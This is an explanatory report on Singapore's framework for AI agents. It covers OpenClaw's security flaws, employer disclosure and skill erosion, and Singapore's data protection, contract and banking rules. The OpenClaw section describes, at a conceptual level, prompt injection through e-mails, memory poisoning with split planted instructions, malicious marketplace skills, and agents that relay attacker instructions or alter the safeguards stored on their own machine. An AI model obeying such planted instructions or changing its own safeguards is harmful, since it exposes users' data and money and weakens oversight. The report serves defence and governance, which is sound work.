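The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 and settled on the name OpenClaw in late January. By then it had gained over 85,000 stars in about a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and began moving the project to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

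IMDA traces the shortage of security controls to OpenClaw's origins as a hobby project. Steinberger had AI write most of the code and released it without extensive security testing. Convenience is another reason. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that wider access makes such agents more interesting and more dangerous.

The developers also designed OpenClaw for one trusted user, or a team whose members trust each other. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent can have it use its tools, and by default the agent runs commands without asking for approval. If the office manager's Slack channel includes anyone she would not trust with her laptop, she has broken the assumption that users trust each other.

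### Reported weaknesses

**Access control.** OpenClaw has the same privileges as the account that installed it, so it can open any file the office manager can, including stored access keys. In Slack, it may obey anyone in the channel. Some owners left their agents reachable from the internet. In February 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 exposed installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. About 63 per cent of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed appeared to let an attacker run commands remotely, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. The company also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that OpenClaw caused them.

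**Exposed data.** When the office manager asks about an invoice, OpenClaw may send the e-mails and files it reads to the company that runs the language model. IMDA warns that users may not realise this. Attackers can also extract data. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* mentions cases of OpenClaw leaking access keys through unsecured connections or manipulated prompts.

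Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and an agent can add skills to itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. The firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Macs. In the summer, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported further examples, including two more data stealers for Macs.

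**Corrupted memory.** An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory that look harmless separately. In IMDA's example, one instruction is to gather all data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another is to export any such collection to an outside backup. Weeks later, a routine report triggers both. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested attacks on a live OpenClaw's memory, identity settings and skills, in 12 scenarios with four leading models. The attacks had consistently high success rates across the models, so switching to a better model is unlikely to be a sufficient defence.

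**Immature code.** By late April, the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed over 400 flaws related to OpenClaw. It rated more than 100 as high-severity and more than ten as critical, meaning a stranger might easily take over the whole system.

### What the developers fixed

Steinberger argues that the raw number of security reports exaggerates the danger. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw website, he writes that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The developers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Some of the invalid reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

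But the developers judge validity by their own trust model, which doesn't count a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's e-mail made the office manager's agent forward her invoices to a stranger, the developers might close the report as invalid, even though the stranger would have her invoices. A falling count of valid reports is therefore good evidence that the code is improving, but much weaker evidence that the agent is safe to use.

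The code has improved. Steinberger lists fixes to login checks, sandboxes and approvals, and a change that keeps passwords out of prompts and logs. The team also scans ClawHub for malicious skills, but the scanner makes many mistakes. About 460 of the more than 700 moderation issues the team closed in one month were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

An outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits gives better evidence. It found 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). By September, the developers had fixed all the flaws that needed action. In one recurring flaw, an agent's permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. The audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, but Trail of Bits is a separate company.

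In September, OpenClaw's documentation still described running commands without approval by default as an intentional choice. Steinberger complains, with some justification, that one widely reported study of OpenClaw's failures tested it with its guardrails switched off. But the thousands of exposed installations belonged to ordinary users who had set them up themselves.

### IMDA's advice under the four parts

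| Part of the framework | Recommendation | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess and bound the risks** | Keep OpenClaw off critical systems | Immature code |
| | Use several agents with narrow jobs | One agent with access to everything |
| | Run it on a separate device, without administrator rights | Access to the user's files and keys |
| **Make humans accountable** | Enforce approval through the system | Planted or forgotten instructions |
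| **Apply technical controls** | Tighten the default settings | Commands from anyone in a chat |
| | Install only trusted skills | Malicious add-ons |
| | Test that the restrictions hold | Access limits that fail in practice |
| | Log every action | Corrupted memory that causes harm later |
| | Install updates and rebuild after an attack | Known flaws and corrupted memory |
| **Enable users to act responsibly** | Train staff | Careless setup and unnoticed data sharing |

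For the office manager's company, critical systems would include payroll and the bank account. IMDA applies this restriction to the open-source version of OpenClaw and mentions that more secure versions exist, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw.

If the company has one agent for the calendar and another for invoices, a malicious meeting invitation should reach only the first. OpenClaw's defaults undermine this separation. Agents often share a gateway, the program that connects them to chat applications, and unless they run in a sandbox, they can read each other's conversations and send each other messages. The calendar agent could pass the attacker's instruction to the invoice agent. To get the benefit IMDA describes, the company would have to change these settings or, better, give each agent its own gateway and login.

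IMDA recommends its usual checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, enforced by structural controls where possible. For instance, the company could give the agent an e-mail account that can save drafts but not send them.

The off switch, the network rules and the log need similar protection. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to change safeguards stored there, so IMDA advises enforcing them from a separate system. It also suggests giving the agent a placeholder instead of a real password. An intermediary program swaps in the password when it forwards a request, so an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot steal the password. The attacker could still misuse the account through the agent until somebody intervenes, so IMDA also wants the permissions to be narrow and short-lived.

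Tests should include attempts to break the rules. The company could ask the agent to open a forbidden file. It could also ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows what it plans to delete and waits for approval. Testers also need to know what the agent does if they refuse. For a wider range of attacks, they could start from *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which tested six agents of this type with 205 test cases in 13 categories, from stealing passwords to disrupting a business.

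By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. If a poisoned e-mail does damage a month after it arrives, the record of it may be gone, so IMDA recommends permanent storage. Restarting does not remove corrupted memory, so the owner has to restore a copy from before the attack. Without a record of the attack, she may not know how far back to go.

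*ASTELD* (2026) compares assessments from several security companies, which give broadly similar advice. Microsoft recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated virtual machine and not using primary work or personal accounts with it, while Trend Micro tells security chiefs to treat it as strictly as a live company server. Sophos is more pessimistic and considers OpenClaw a research project that belongs in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. All of these firms sell security products, but the measured failures support their caution.

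### Without a team or a contract

The framework is written for organisations, and it fits fairly well when a company has formally approved OpenClaw. The main gap is that no supplier will promise the company a repair within two days or compensation for a breach. According to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy in docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, the project is a "labor of love" with no budget for paid bug reports. The company can still use IMDA's fallback for weak contracts, which is to narrow the agent's task or choose another product. It can also inspect the code, which vendors often keep secret, if it has someone able to do so.

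OpenClaw's frequent updates also make it hard to follow IMDA's advice to install fixes promptly and review important changes. OpenClaw had issued over 100 updates by late April, and version 2.0, released in August, combined more than 16,000 sets of changes, according to OpenClaw. A company can do both by first running automated tests on a copy. Individual users should probably install updates without reviewing them, because attackers can look up the flaws in old versions.

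If the office manager installed OpenClaw without telling anyone, most of the framework was never applied, because no one assessed the risk, chose the checkpoints or trained her. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns security chiefs that employees may adopt it with or without approval. A central register of agents would not include it, and because it works through her accounts, everything it does may appear in the company's records as hers.

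The office manager's employer therefore has to rely on controls that work without her cooperation. It can stop work laptops from running unapproved software and require permission before outside programs connect to company e-mail. It can also require a colleague, using a separate account, to confirm every payment she makes, so that an agent using her login cannot complete one alone. Training can explain the danger, but an approved alternative would do more to remove her reason for hiding the agent.

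A private person is deployer, approver and user at once. IMDA does address individuals, advising them to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. They can follow much of the simpler advice:

- **Survives largely intact:** using a spare device and separate accounts, limiting access to files, avoiding unknown skills and installing updates.
- **Survives in a weaker form:** approving risky actions, keeping logs and testing restrictions. Nobody checks whether the user does these things well, though she knows her own affairs better than a hired reviewer would.
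- **Mostly fails:** dividing responsibilities, negotiating contracts, monitoring the agent in real time and running a separate system for passwords and network rules.

Even the simpler advice makes an assistant less useful. On a spare device with no personal data, it cannot answer the user's e-mails or arrange her appointments, which are the tasks many people want it for. IMDA accepts that users must trade safety against usefulness and asks them to do so deliberately. That is a lot to expect, because most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems, as Shea-Blymyer told Fortune. The people who wrote to the user also bear some of the risk, since their messages are in her inbox.

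Safer defaults would help private users most, because they protect people who never read any guidance. The developers set those defaults, while IMDA's case study is mainly advice for users.

### How other governments responded

China was stricter with sensitive institutions, and in March 2026 it moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw by state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. On 23 March it also released security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, including some of the parties that can change the defaults. IMDA lists this guidance among its references. Several Chinese local governments, however, announced support for businesses building on OpenClaw.

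The Dutch data protection authority warned people in February not to use OpenClaw on systems containing sensitive data, according to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026). IMDA gives similar advice but explains more about how to experiment safely. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) reads the case study as a sign of what regulators will expect from companies. The case study would have little influence on private users, and China's restrictions on institutions do not cover them either.

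## Workplace HR and finance agents: informing users and keeping skills

Unlike the office manager who chose to install OpenClaw and had to discover its dangers herself, most employees will use agents their employer has chosen, such as one that answers questions about leave or prepares the monthly accounts. The fourth part of the framework covers what employers should tell and teach these users.

### Two kinds of user

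IMDA distinguishes people who interact with an agent from people who use one to do their own work. The first group includes an employee who asks an HR agent how much leave she has left and a customer who complains to a customer service agent. These agents act for the organisation, so their users mainly need information about the agent. The second group includes an accountant who has a finance agent prepare the month-end entries. That agent acts for him, so he needs training as well as the same information.

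For the leave agent, IMDA's advice might look like this:

| What users should know | What the employer could tell them |
|---|---|
| That they are dealing with an agent | A notice in the chat window itself, because few people read separate documentation |
| What it may do | It can look up a leave balance and submit a request, but cannot approve one |
| How it uses data | Which records it reads, what it stores and, where necessary, a request for consent |
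| Whom to contact | The HR officer responsible for the agent, in case it malfunctions or the employee disputes a decision |
| What they must do themselves | Check the dates before submitting a request |

The accountant's training should cover which tasks suit the agent, which data to keep away from it and how to write clear instructions. He should also learn how agents commonly fail, such as by inventing a figure or repeating a failed step in a loop. IMDA recommends refresher courses, as well as a way for users to report the errors they correct so that the company can improve the agent. This training is in addition to what people need before they approve an agent's actions.

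### Workday's recruiting and scheduling agents

Workday sells software for managing staff and money, and runs several agents in its own HR and finance departments. Its Recruiter Agent helps screen job applicants, and its Conversational Scheduling Agent arranges interviews and orientation sessions. In its case study for IMDA, Workday describes how it informs these agents' users.

A hiring manager who opens an agent in Slack or Microsoft Teams is told in the interface that it uses AI and supports a limited range of actions. Factsheets give the details. The agents can compare applicants with the job's requirements, summarise their profiles, remind people about interviews and collect feedback afterwards. They cannot decide whom to hire or promote, or initiate changes to employee records. The case study does not explain whether software enforces these limits or the agents are only instructed to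 follow them.

The Recruiter Agent also gives reasons for its recommendations, including the data it considered, the factors that mattered most and any uncertainties. If it marks an applicant down for a two-year gap in employment, a manager who knows that the applicant was caring for a relative can disregard the gap. But she needs the explanation to mention the gap, and an explanation that doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasons might leave it out.

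The case study covers notices for people who use the agents, but not what applicants are told about the screening. Applicants also fit poorly into IMDA's two groups, because they may never exchange a message with the agent that assesses them. The 2020 framework is more useful to them, since in it PDPC advised companies to tell people how an AI decision affects them and how to contest it.

### An information card for chatbots

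If the applicant uses a chatbot on the company's careers page, IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* also apply. They ask organisations to publish an information card for each chatbot that outsiders can use. IMDA released the guidelines on 20 July 2026 and describes them as among the first of their kind in the world, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026).

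IMDA interviewed chatbot users in Singapore and found that they cared about four questions: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to their data, and how to report a problem. A card should give at least one specific, useful answer to each, not a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously". The chatbot should show a safety statement and a link to the card at first use, and keep the card easy to reach afterwards. The organisation should update the card after a significant change, such as a new model that handles sensitive topics differently.

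The guidelines exclude tools that only employees use, so they do not cover a company's internal leave agent. IMDA acknowledges that "agentic assistants" may not fit neatly into its chatbot categories. It advises organisations to consider whether a chatbot takes actions for the user, which suggests that they should disclose more about a chatbot that can submit a job application than about one that only describes vacancies.

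IMDA hopes the cards will help people compare chatbots, but it lets organisations describe how well their safeguards work without giving figures. Two careers chatbots with very different error rates could both have cards saying that the company has tested the chatbot and that it sometimes makes mistakes.

The guidelines are voluntary. When MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, MDDI (2026) replied that it would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harm may result and how well existing measures work.

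### Ant International's readable procedures

Ant International, a digital payments company, uses agents internally for tasks such as checking data quality and detecting cyberattacks. It is trying out a system that lets employees design agents' work themselves, whereas a factsheet tells users what somebody else's agent does.

Under the High-Order Program (HOP) framework, an employee describes a goal in plain language. The software turns this goal into a step-by-step procedure that compliance officers and other specialists can read and edit. Once the employee confirms the procedure, the software converts it into code that the company can run repeatedly.

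Ant International gives the example of a reverse shell, an attack in which malicious code makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker. The connection can look like ordinary traffic, and an employee may have no fixed procedure for finding it. She can start by asking HOP whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. HOP suggests a procedure, such as checking file names, file locations and the addresses that computers are contacting. It gives confidence scores with its proposals, and she works with it to revise the procedure until she is satisfied.

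The finished workflow checks its own output. One check tries to reconstruct the original task from the answer, which could reveal that the agent has answered a different question. Others compare the answer with those of other language models or check its format. If a check fails, the workflow tries again and tells the user, and it stops after a set number of failures.

A readable procedure helps only a reader who knows the subject. Someone unfamiliar with reverse shells might approve a sensible-looking list that omits the most revealing sign. Because the reader approves the text and not the code the company runs, someone also has to test that the code matches the text. Ant International gives no figures on how many attacks the workflow finds or misses.

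Employees could also use the written procedure to do the work by hand if the agent broke down, provided they still had the skill.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

IMDA treats the loss of such skills, which staff usually learn through entry-level work, as a risk to business continuity.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm where this happened. For years, the firm had used software to account for its clients' fixed assets, such as vehicles and machinery. An accountant doing this by hand has to work out, for example, that a S$60,000 van with a five-year life and no resale value loses S$12,000 of book value each year. If the client sells the van for S$40,000 after two years, when its book value is S$36,000, the client records a gain of S$4,000.

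iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that when the firm switched to less automated software, its accountants could no longer do the work, which caused major problems for clients. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the accountants became complacent as they relied more on the software. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped maintaining their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully, which made them rely on it still more. Workers and managers may not notice this loss of skill, because the accounts still look right while the software works.

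Of the available studies, this one is the closest match to a finance agent. The software did the whole task, the accountants remained accountable for it, and losing the skill disrupted the business. But the researchers chose the firm because it had lost a skill, so the case shows how skill loss can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The software was also more predictable than an agent built on a language model. An agent's unexpected mistakes might keep users more alert, or might do more damage once users have stopped checking its work.

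### Do people lose skills they already have?

IMDA illustrates skill loss with a study that found nearly the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examined 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour.

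When the assistant had occasional outages, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before its introduction, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* summarizes this research as suggesting that the system did not deskill the workforce.

The study is compatible with IMDA's warning because the workers still handled every conversation and saw good replies all day, which is a form of training. Workers get no such practice when an AI agent handles complaints on its own. The study is therefore reassuring about AI assistants, but IMDA is mainly worried about agents that do the work in people's place.

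Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of those done in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of those done in the three months after.

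The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who advised caution about blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

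| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences such as patients' age, inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The trial does not rule out a small loss of skill among them, but it makes a loss as large as the Polish figures suggest unlikely. However, the two studies counted different growths.

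These doctors kept examining patients themselves, much like a recruiter who reads applications alongside an agent's ranking. A recruiter who sees only the agent's shortlist gets much less practice, so her employer can take little reassurance from the Norwegian result.

### Do beginners learn less with AI?

New staff may never acquire the skills that experienced staff risk losing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a later quiz taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster.

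Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Those who generated code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

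A second experiment found a similar gap between how well people did a task and how much they learned from it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 students three programming tasks. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the tasks, against 69 per cent for students with ordinary web search. Two days later, the ChatGPT group scored 39 per cent on questions about the work, against 52 per cent for the search group. The difference was nearly as large immediately after the tasks, which suggests that the ChatGPT group had learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

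*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined a larger set of studies and found no clear harm to learning on average. It covered ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) higher than the others. When they could not, those who had learned with AI scored 0.06 lower, which is close to zero, and the margin of error allows for a modest harm or a modest benefit.

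A junior accountant learning tax rules with an agent is in a similar position to these students, so the studies apply to her fairly well in one respect. Good work she produces with AI is weak evidence that she could do it alone. The studies are less informative about her skill after three years in the job, because the two experiments used short tasks and chat assistants, whereas an agent can complete the work without showing her the steps.

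IMDA advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and practice to keep them. An accounting team could prepare the asset accounts of one in ten clients by hand each month, rotating the clients and the staff, and then compare the results with the agent's. This would take time, but it would also reveal some of the agent's errors. Managers should test the skill with the agent switched off. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people performed better with AI than they did later without it.

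### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

IMDA mentions double-checking "all information provided by the agent" as one duty that a company may give its users. This can be reasonable for accountants, because checking entries is part of their job. They can compare the entries with invoices and bank records if they still have the skill and the company gives them the time.

The employee asking about leave is in a weaker position because she asked the agent a question she could not answer herself. Checking every answer would also defeat the purpose of the agent. If the agent answers 1,000 questions a day and each check takes three minutes, employees would spend a combined 50 hours a day checking. The company can foresee that most employees will not check.

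A warning informs her if it identifies a likely error and gives her a practical way to find it. The agent could say that its figures are sometimes wrong for part-time staff, and link to the relevant rule and her leave record. A general instruction to verify everything gives her almost nothing to act on, and mainly lets the company shift blame. IMDA's chatbot guidelines are lenient here. Their example of an adequate disclosure says that a chatbot can make factual errors and users should verify its responses before relying on them for important decisions.

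Under IMDA's framework, a company remains accountable for the agent it deploys even if it gives users such a warning. IMDA says that accountability "also extends" to users, but it wants them to have enough information to hold the deployer to account. Under the chatbot guidelines, deployers are primarily responsible for being open with users, and should assess the risks and apply adequate safeguards before launch.

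If an HR agent tells an employee that she has 14 days of leave when she has 10, and she books a holiday on that basis, her failure to check does not relieve the company of responsibility. The company chose the agent, decided how thoroughly to test it and can see its logs. It should put her case right and find out how many other people received the same wrong answer.

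## Legal force in Singapore: banking guidelines, data protection and Parliament

The framework creates no offence, licence or right to sue. Companies do not have to register their agents or report on how they follow the advice, and IMDA cannot fine them for ignoring it. For example, IMDA holds an employer accountable when its HR agent gives an employee the wrong leave balance, but it cannot make the employer pay for the lost holiday.

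Existing law still binds the deployer. The framework can also gain legal force indirectly. If a vendor promises in a contract to follow it and then does not, the customer can sue for breach. A shop that falsely tells consumers it follows the framework may commit an unfair practice under the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act.

### One failure under four kinds of law

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle returns. A customer sends back a table and asks for her S$480 refund. The agent pays it to another customer with a similar name. It then e-mails the first customer a confirmation and attaches a file with the names, addresses and purchases of 600 other people.

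| Area of law | Main question | Likely result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Data protection** | Did the shop make reasonable arrangements to protect the data? | It must report the leak, and may face a fine |
| **Contract** | Did the shop do what it had agreed to do? | It still owes the customer S$480 |
| **Negligence** | Did the shop owe the injured person a duty of care, and did its carelessness cause the loss? | It may owe damages |
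| **Sector rules** | Does a regulator supervise this kind of business? | Nothing further, though a bank would face several more duties |

The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) requires "reasonable security arrangements", so a leak alone does not prove that the shop broke the law. The PDPC would examine why it happened. If the agent could read the whole customer database when it needed only one order at a time, the shop would struggle to defend its arrangements. The shop must also notify the PDPC within three days of establishing that the leak is serious enough to report, which includes any leak affecting 500 or more people. The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A shop with a turnover of S$30 million could be fined up to S$3 million, although the PDPC's actual fines have been much smaller.

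An organisation that buys the agent from a vendor would still have these duties. After attackers stole the data of 1.5 million patients from the healthcare group SingHealth in 2018, the PDPC fined SingHealth S$250,000 and its technology provider S$750,000.

The contract claim is the simplest, because the customer does not have to prove anything about AI. The shop owed her S$480 and paid another customer instead. It can ask him to return the money as a mistaken payment, though he may have a defence if he has spent it in good faith. Whether the shop can recover its losses from the vendor depends on their contract, which may limit the vendor's liability to a few months' fees.

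Negligence matters most to people who have no contract with the company they blame. Suppose a fraudster uses the leaked file to trick one of the 600 customers, and she sues the vendor. She would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss. Causation is difficult to prove if the fraudster could have found her address elsewhere. The PDPA gives her a separate right to sue an organisation that breaks certain PDPA rules. In *Reed v Bellingham* (2022), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that emotional distress can be enough for such a claim, but that losing control of personal data is not.

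If the shop were a bank, the Banking Act would also make it an offence to disclose customer information except in listed circumstances. The bank would have to notify the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, within an hour of discovering a sufficiently serious technology incident.

### Where the law on agents' acts is unsettled

In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts for another. An AI agent is neither, and nobody can sue it, so any liability falls on the people and companies behind it. This causes little difficulty in data protection, where the duty already belongs to the organisation. Contract and negligence are harder, because both can depend on what somebody knew or should have done.

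Under the Electronic Transactions Act 2010, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it and no person reviewed it. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts if the system accepts a bargain that the other side offered by mistake. Knowledge can determine whether a mistaken bargain is binding. In 2005, the Court of Appeal released an online seller from contracts to supply printers worth S$3,854 each for S$66 because the buyers had known the price was an error.

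In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the court applied this rule to software. Because of a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 made trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were based on a mistake. Since no person at B2C2 had agreed to the individual trades, the majority considered what its programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known of any mistake, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

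That approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It may not suit an agent built on a language model, whose choices no programmer specified. The furniture shop's purchasing agent might find S$500 chairs listed at S$5, order 1,000 and record in its log that the price is "probably an error". A court that looked only at what employees knew might hold the seller to the price, while one that treated the log as the shop's own knowledge might release the seller from the contract. The second result seems fairer to the seller, but the court would be relying on a log that may not reflect why the agent placed the order.

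Negligence has a different gap because software is not an employee. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, but a victim of an agent's mistake would probably have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in testing the agent or limiting its access. If the company took every reasonable precaution, the victim might recover nothing in negligence, so IMDA's idea of accountability is wider than legal liability.

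### The framework as a measure of reasonable care

Courts in common-law countries, including Singapore, often look at codes of practice and industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care required, but these do not settle the question. A company can follow common practice and still be negligent, or depart from it for a good reason.

The furniture shop's customer could cite the framework to argue that a government agency had published a free warning about agents with too much access and had recommended limiting their access to what each task needs. Ignoring a simple precaution against a known risk looks careless, even if no one was obliged to read the document.

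The shop could reply that IMDA wrote the framework as good practice rather than as a legal minimum. Much of it is also too general to show that a company fell short. A court could easily decide whether the shop had restricted the agent's database access, but would find it harder to decide whether the shop was right to judge its residual risk tolerable, because IMDA sets no threshold. A court should also judge the shop by what was known when the failure happened, so advice that first appeared in version 1.5 would carry little weight against a company whose agent failed in February 2026.

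The framework may first have legal effect through the PDPC. IMDA serves as the PDPC, so the agency that decides whether a company's security arrangements were "reasonable" also wrote the advice on securing agents. It is unlikely to disregard that advice when investigating a leak. A company that follows the framework will also have logs, test results and a written risk assessment to show an investigator. But those records may count against the company if they show that it identified the risk and launched the agent anyway.

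### The data protection guidelines of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, the PDPC published its final Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI, which explain how the PDPA applies to generative AI. It had consulted the public from 2 June to 1 July, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*. The guidelines cover collecting and reusing data to develop AI, how responsibilities are divided among the companies involved, and requests from individuals about their data.

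The guidelines are advisory, but they interpret duties that bind companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026), which gives them more practical force than the agentic framework. A company may disagree with the PDPC's reading of the law, but the PDPC will probably apply that reading if it investigates.

Their clearest rule is that a company seeking consent to use personal data to train or fine-tune a generative model on a large scale must mention that use expressly in its notice. A phrase like "new product development" is too general. Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI* reports that the June draft also called for notices to explain which categories of data the company would use, what the model was meant to do, and how people could refuse or withdraw consent.

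Suppose the furniture shop wants to improve its returns agent by fine-tuning the model on three years of customer conversations. Customers gave their details to get a table delivered or a refund paid. If the shop needs their consent, a line about improving services in its old privacy policy would probably not be enough.

The guidelines also apply to personal data that a company processes through a finished system, according to CADE Project's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems*. A shop that never trains a model therefore still has to consider them. In the draft, the PDPC set out duties for model providers, system providers and deployers, including protecting data and not keeping it too long. It also recognised that correcting or removing data can be technically difficult. If a customer changes her address, the shop can easily update its database, but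 the old address may remain in the agent's long-term memory, and the agent could send her next order there. If the shop used the address to train a model, removing it from the model may be impractical.

Deployers also have to reconcile these duties with IMDA's advice on logging. Detailed logs may contain thousands of customers' addresses, and the PDPA does not allow a company to keep personal data once it no longer has a legal or business need for them. The shop could log reference numbers instead of names, as Terminal 3's payroll agent does, and set a date for deleting the rest.

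### What the financial regulator expects

Banks face more demanding expectations. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to every financial institution and every form of AI.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and should identify, assess and manage those risks from an AI system's development to its retirement. They should also manage the risks of third-party AI and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk, so a small insurer can do less than a bank.

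MAS expects the board and senior management to set the institution's risk appetite, policies and procedures. This partly answers who decides how many defective memos a private bank may accept, a question IMDA leaves open. The board still chooses, but a supervisor can ask it to explain the choice. An institution also remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

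In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed that institutions keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. These criteria resemble IMDA's factors, with reliance playing a similar role to autonomy. The draft also covered data, fairness, human oversight, testing and monitoring.

The guidelines explicitly cover AI agents, as Digital Policy Alert notes, but are not specifically about them. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on agents. Until then, IMDA's framework offers banks much more detail on tools, checkpoints and agent identities.

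Institutions also have until 7 October 2027 before the sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect, and another year for those on life cycle controls and staff capability. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) shows that MAS first proposed a 12-month transition for all sections. The life cycle controls are the part most relevant to agents because they include testing and monitoring, but banks need not have all of them in place until more than two and a half years after IMDA first recommended similar ones.

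In March 2026, MAS released a handbook to help banks start earlier, with case studies that 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped develop.

| | IMDA's framework, for any firm | MAS's guidelines, for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Agents built on generative AI | All AI, including agents |
| **Leadership** | Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for | The board and senior management set the risk appetite and oversee the risks |
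| **Third-party AI** | The deployer is accountable, and should seek suitable contract terms or narrow the task | The bank is accountable, and should manage the risks |
| **Detail on agents** | Extensive, with case studies | Limited, with more consultation due in 2027 |
| **Timing** | Available since January 2026, with no deadline | October 2027 for some parts and October 2028 for the rest |
| **Who checks** | Nobody, unless the firm hires a tester | MAS, as part of its supervision |
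| **Effect of ignoring it** | None directly | A possible worsening of MAS's view of the bank's risk |

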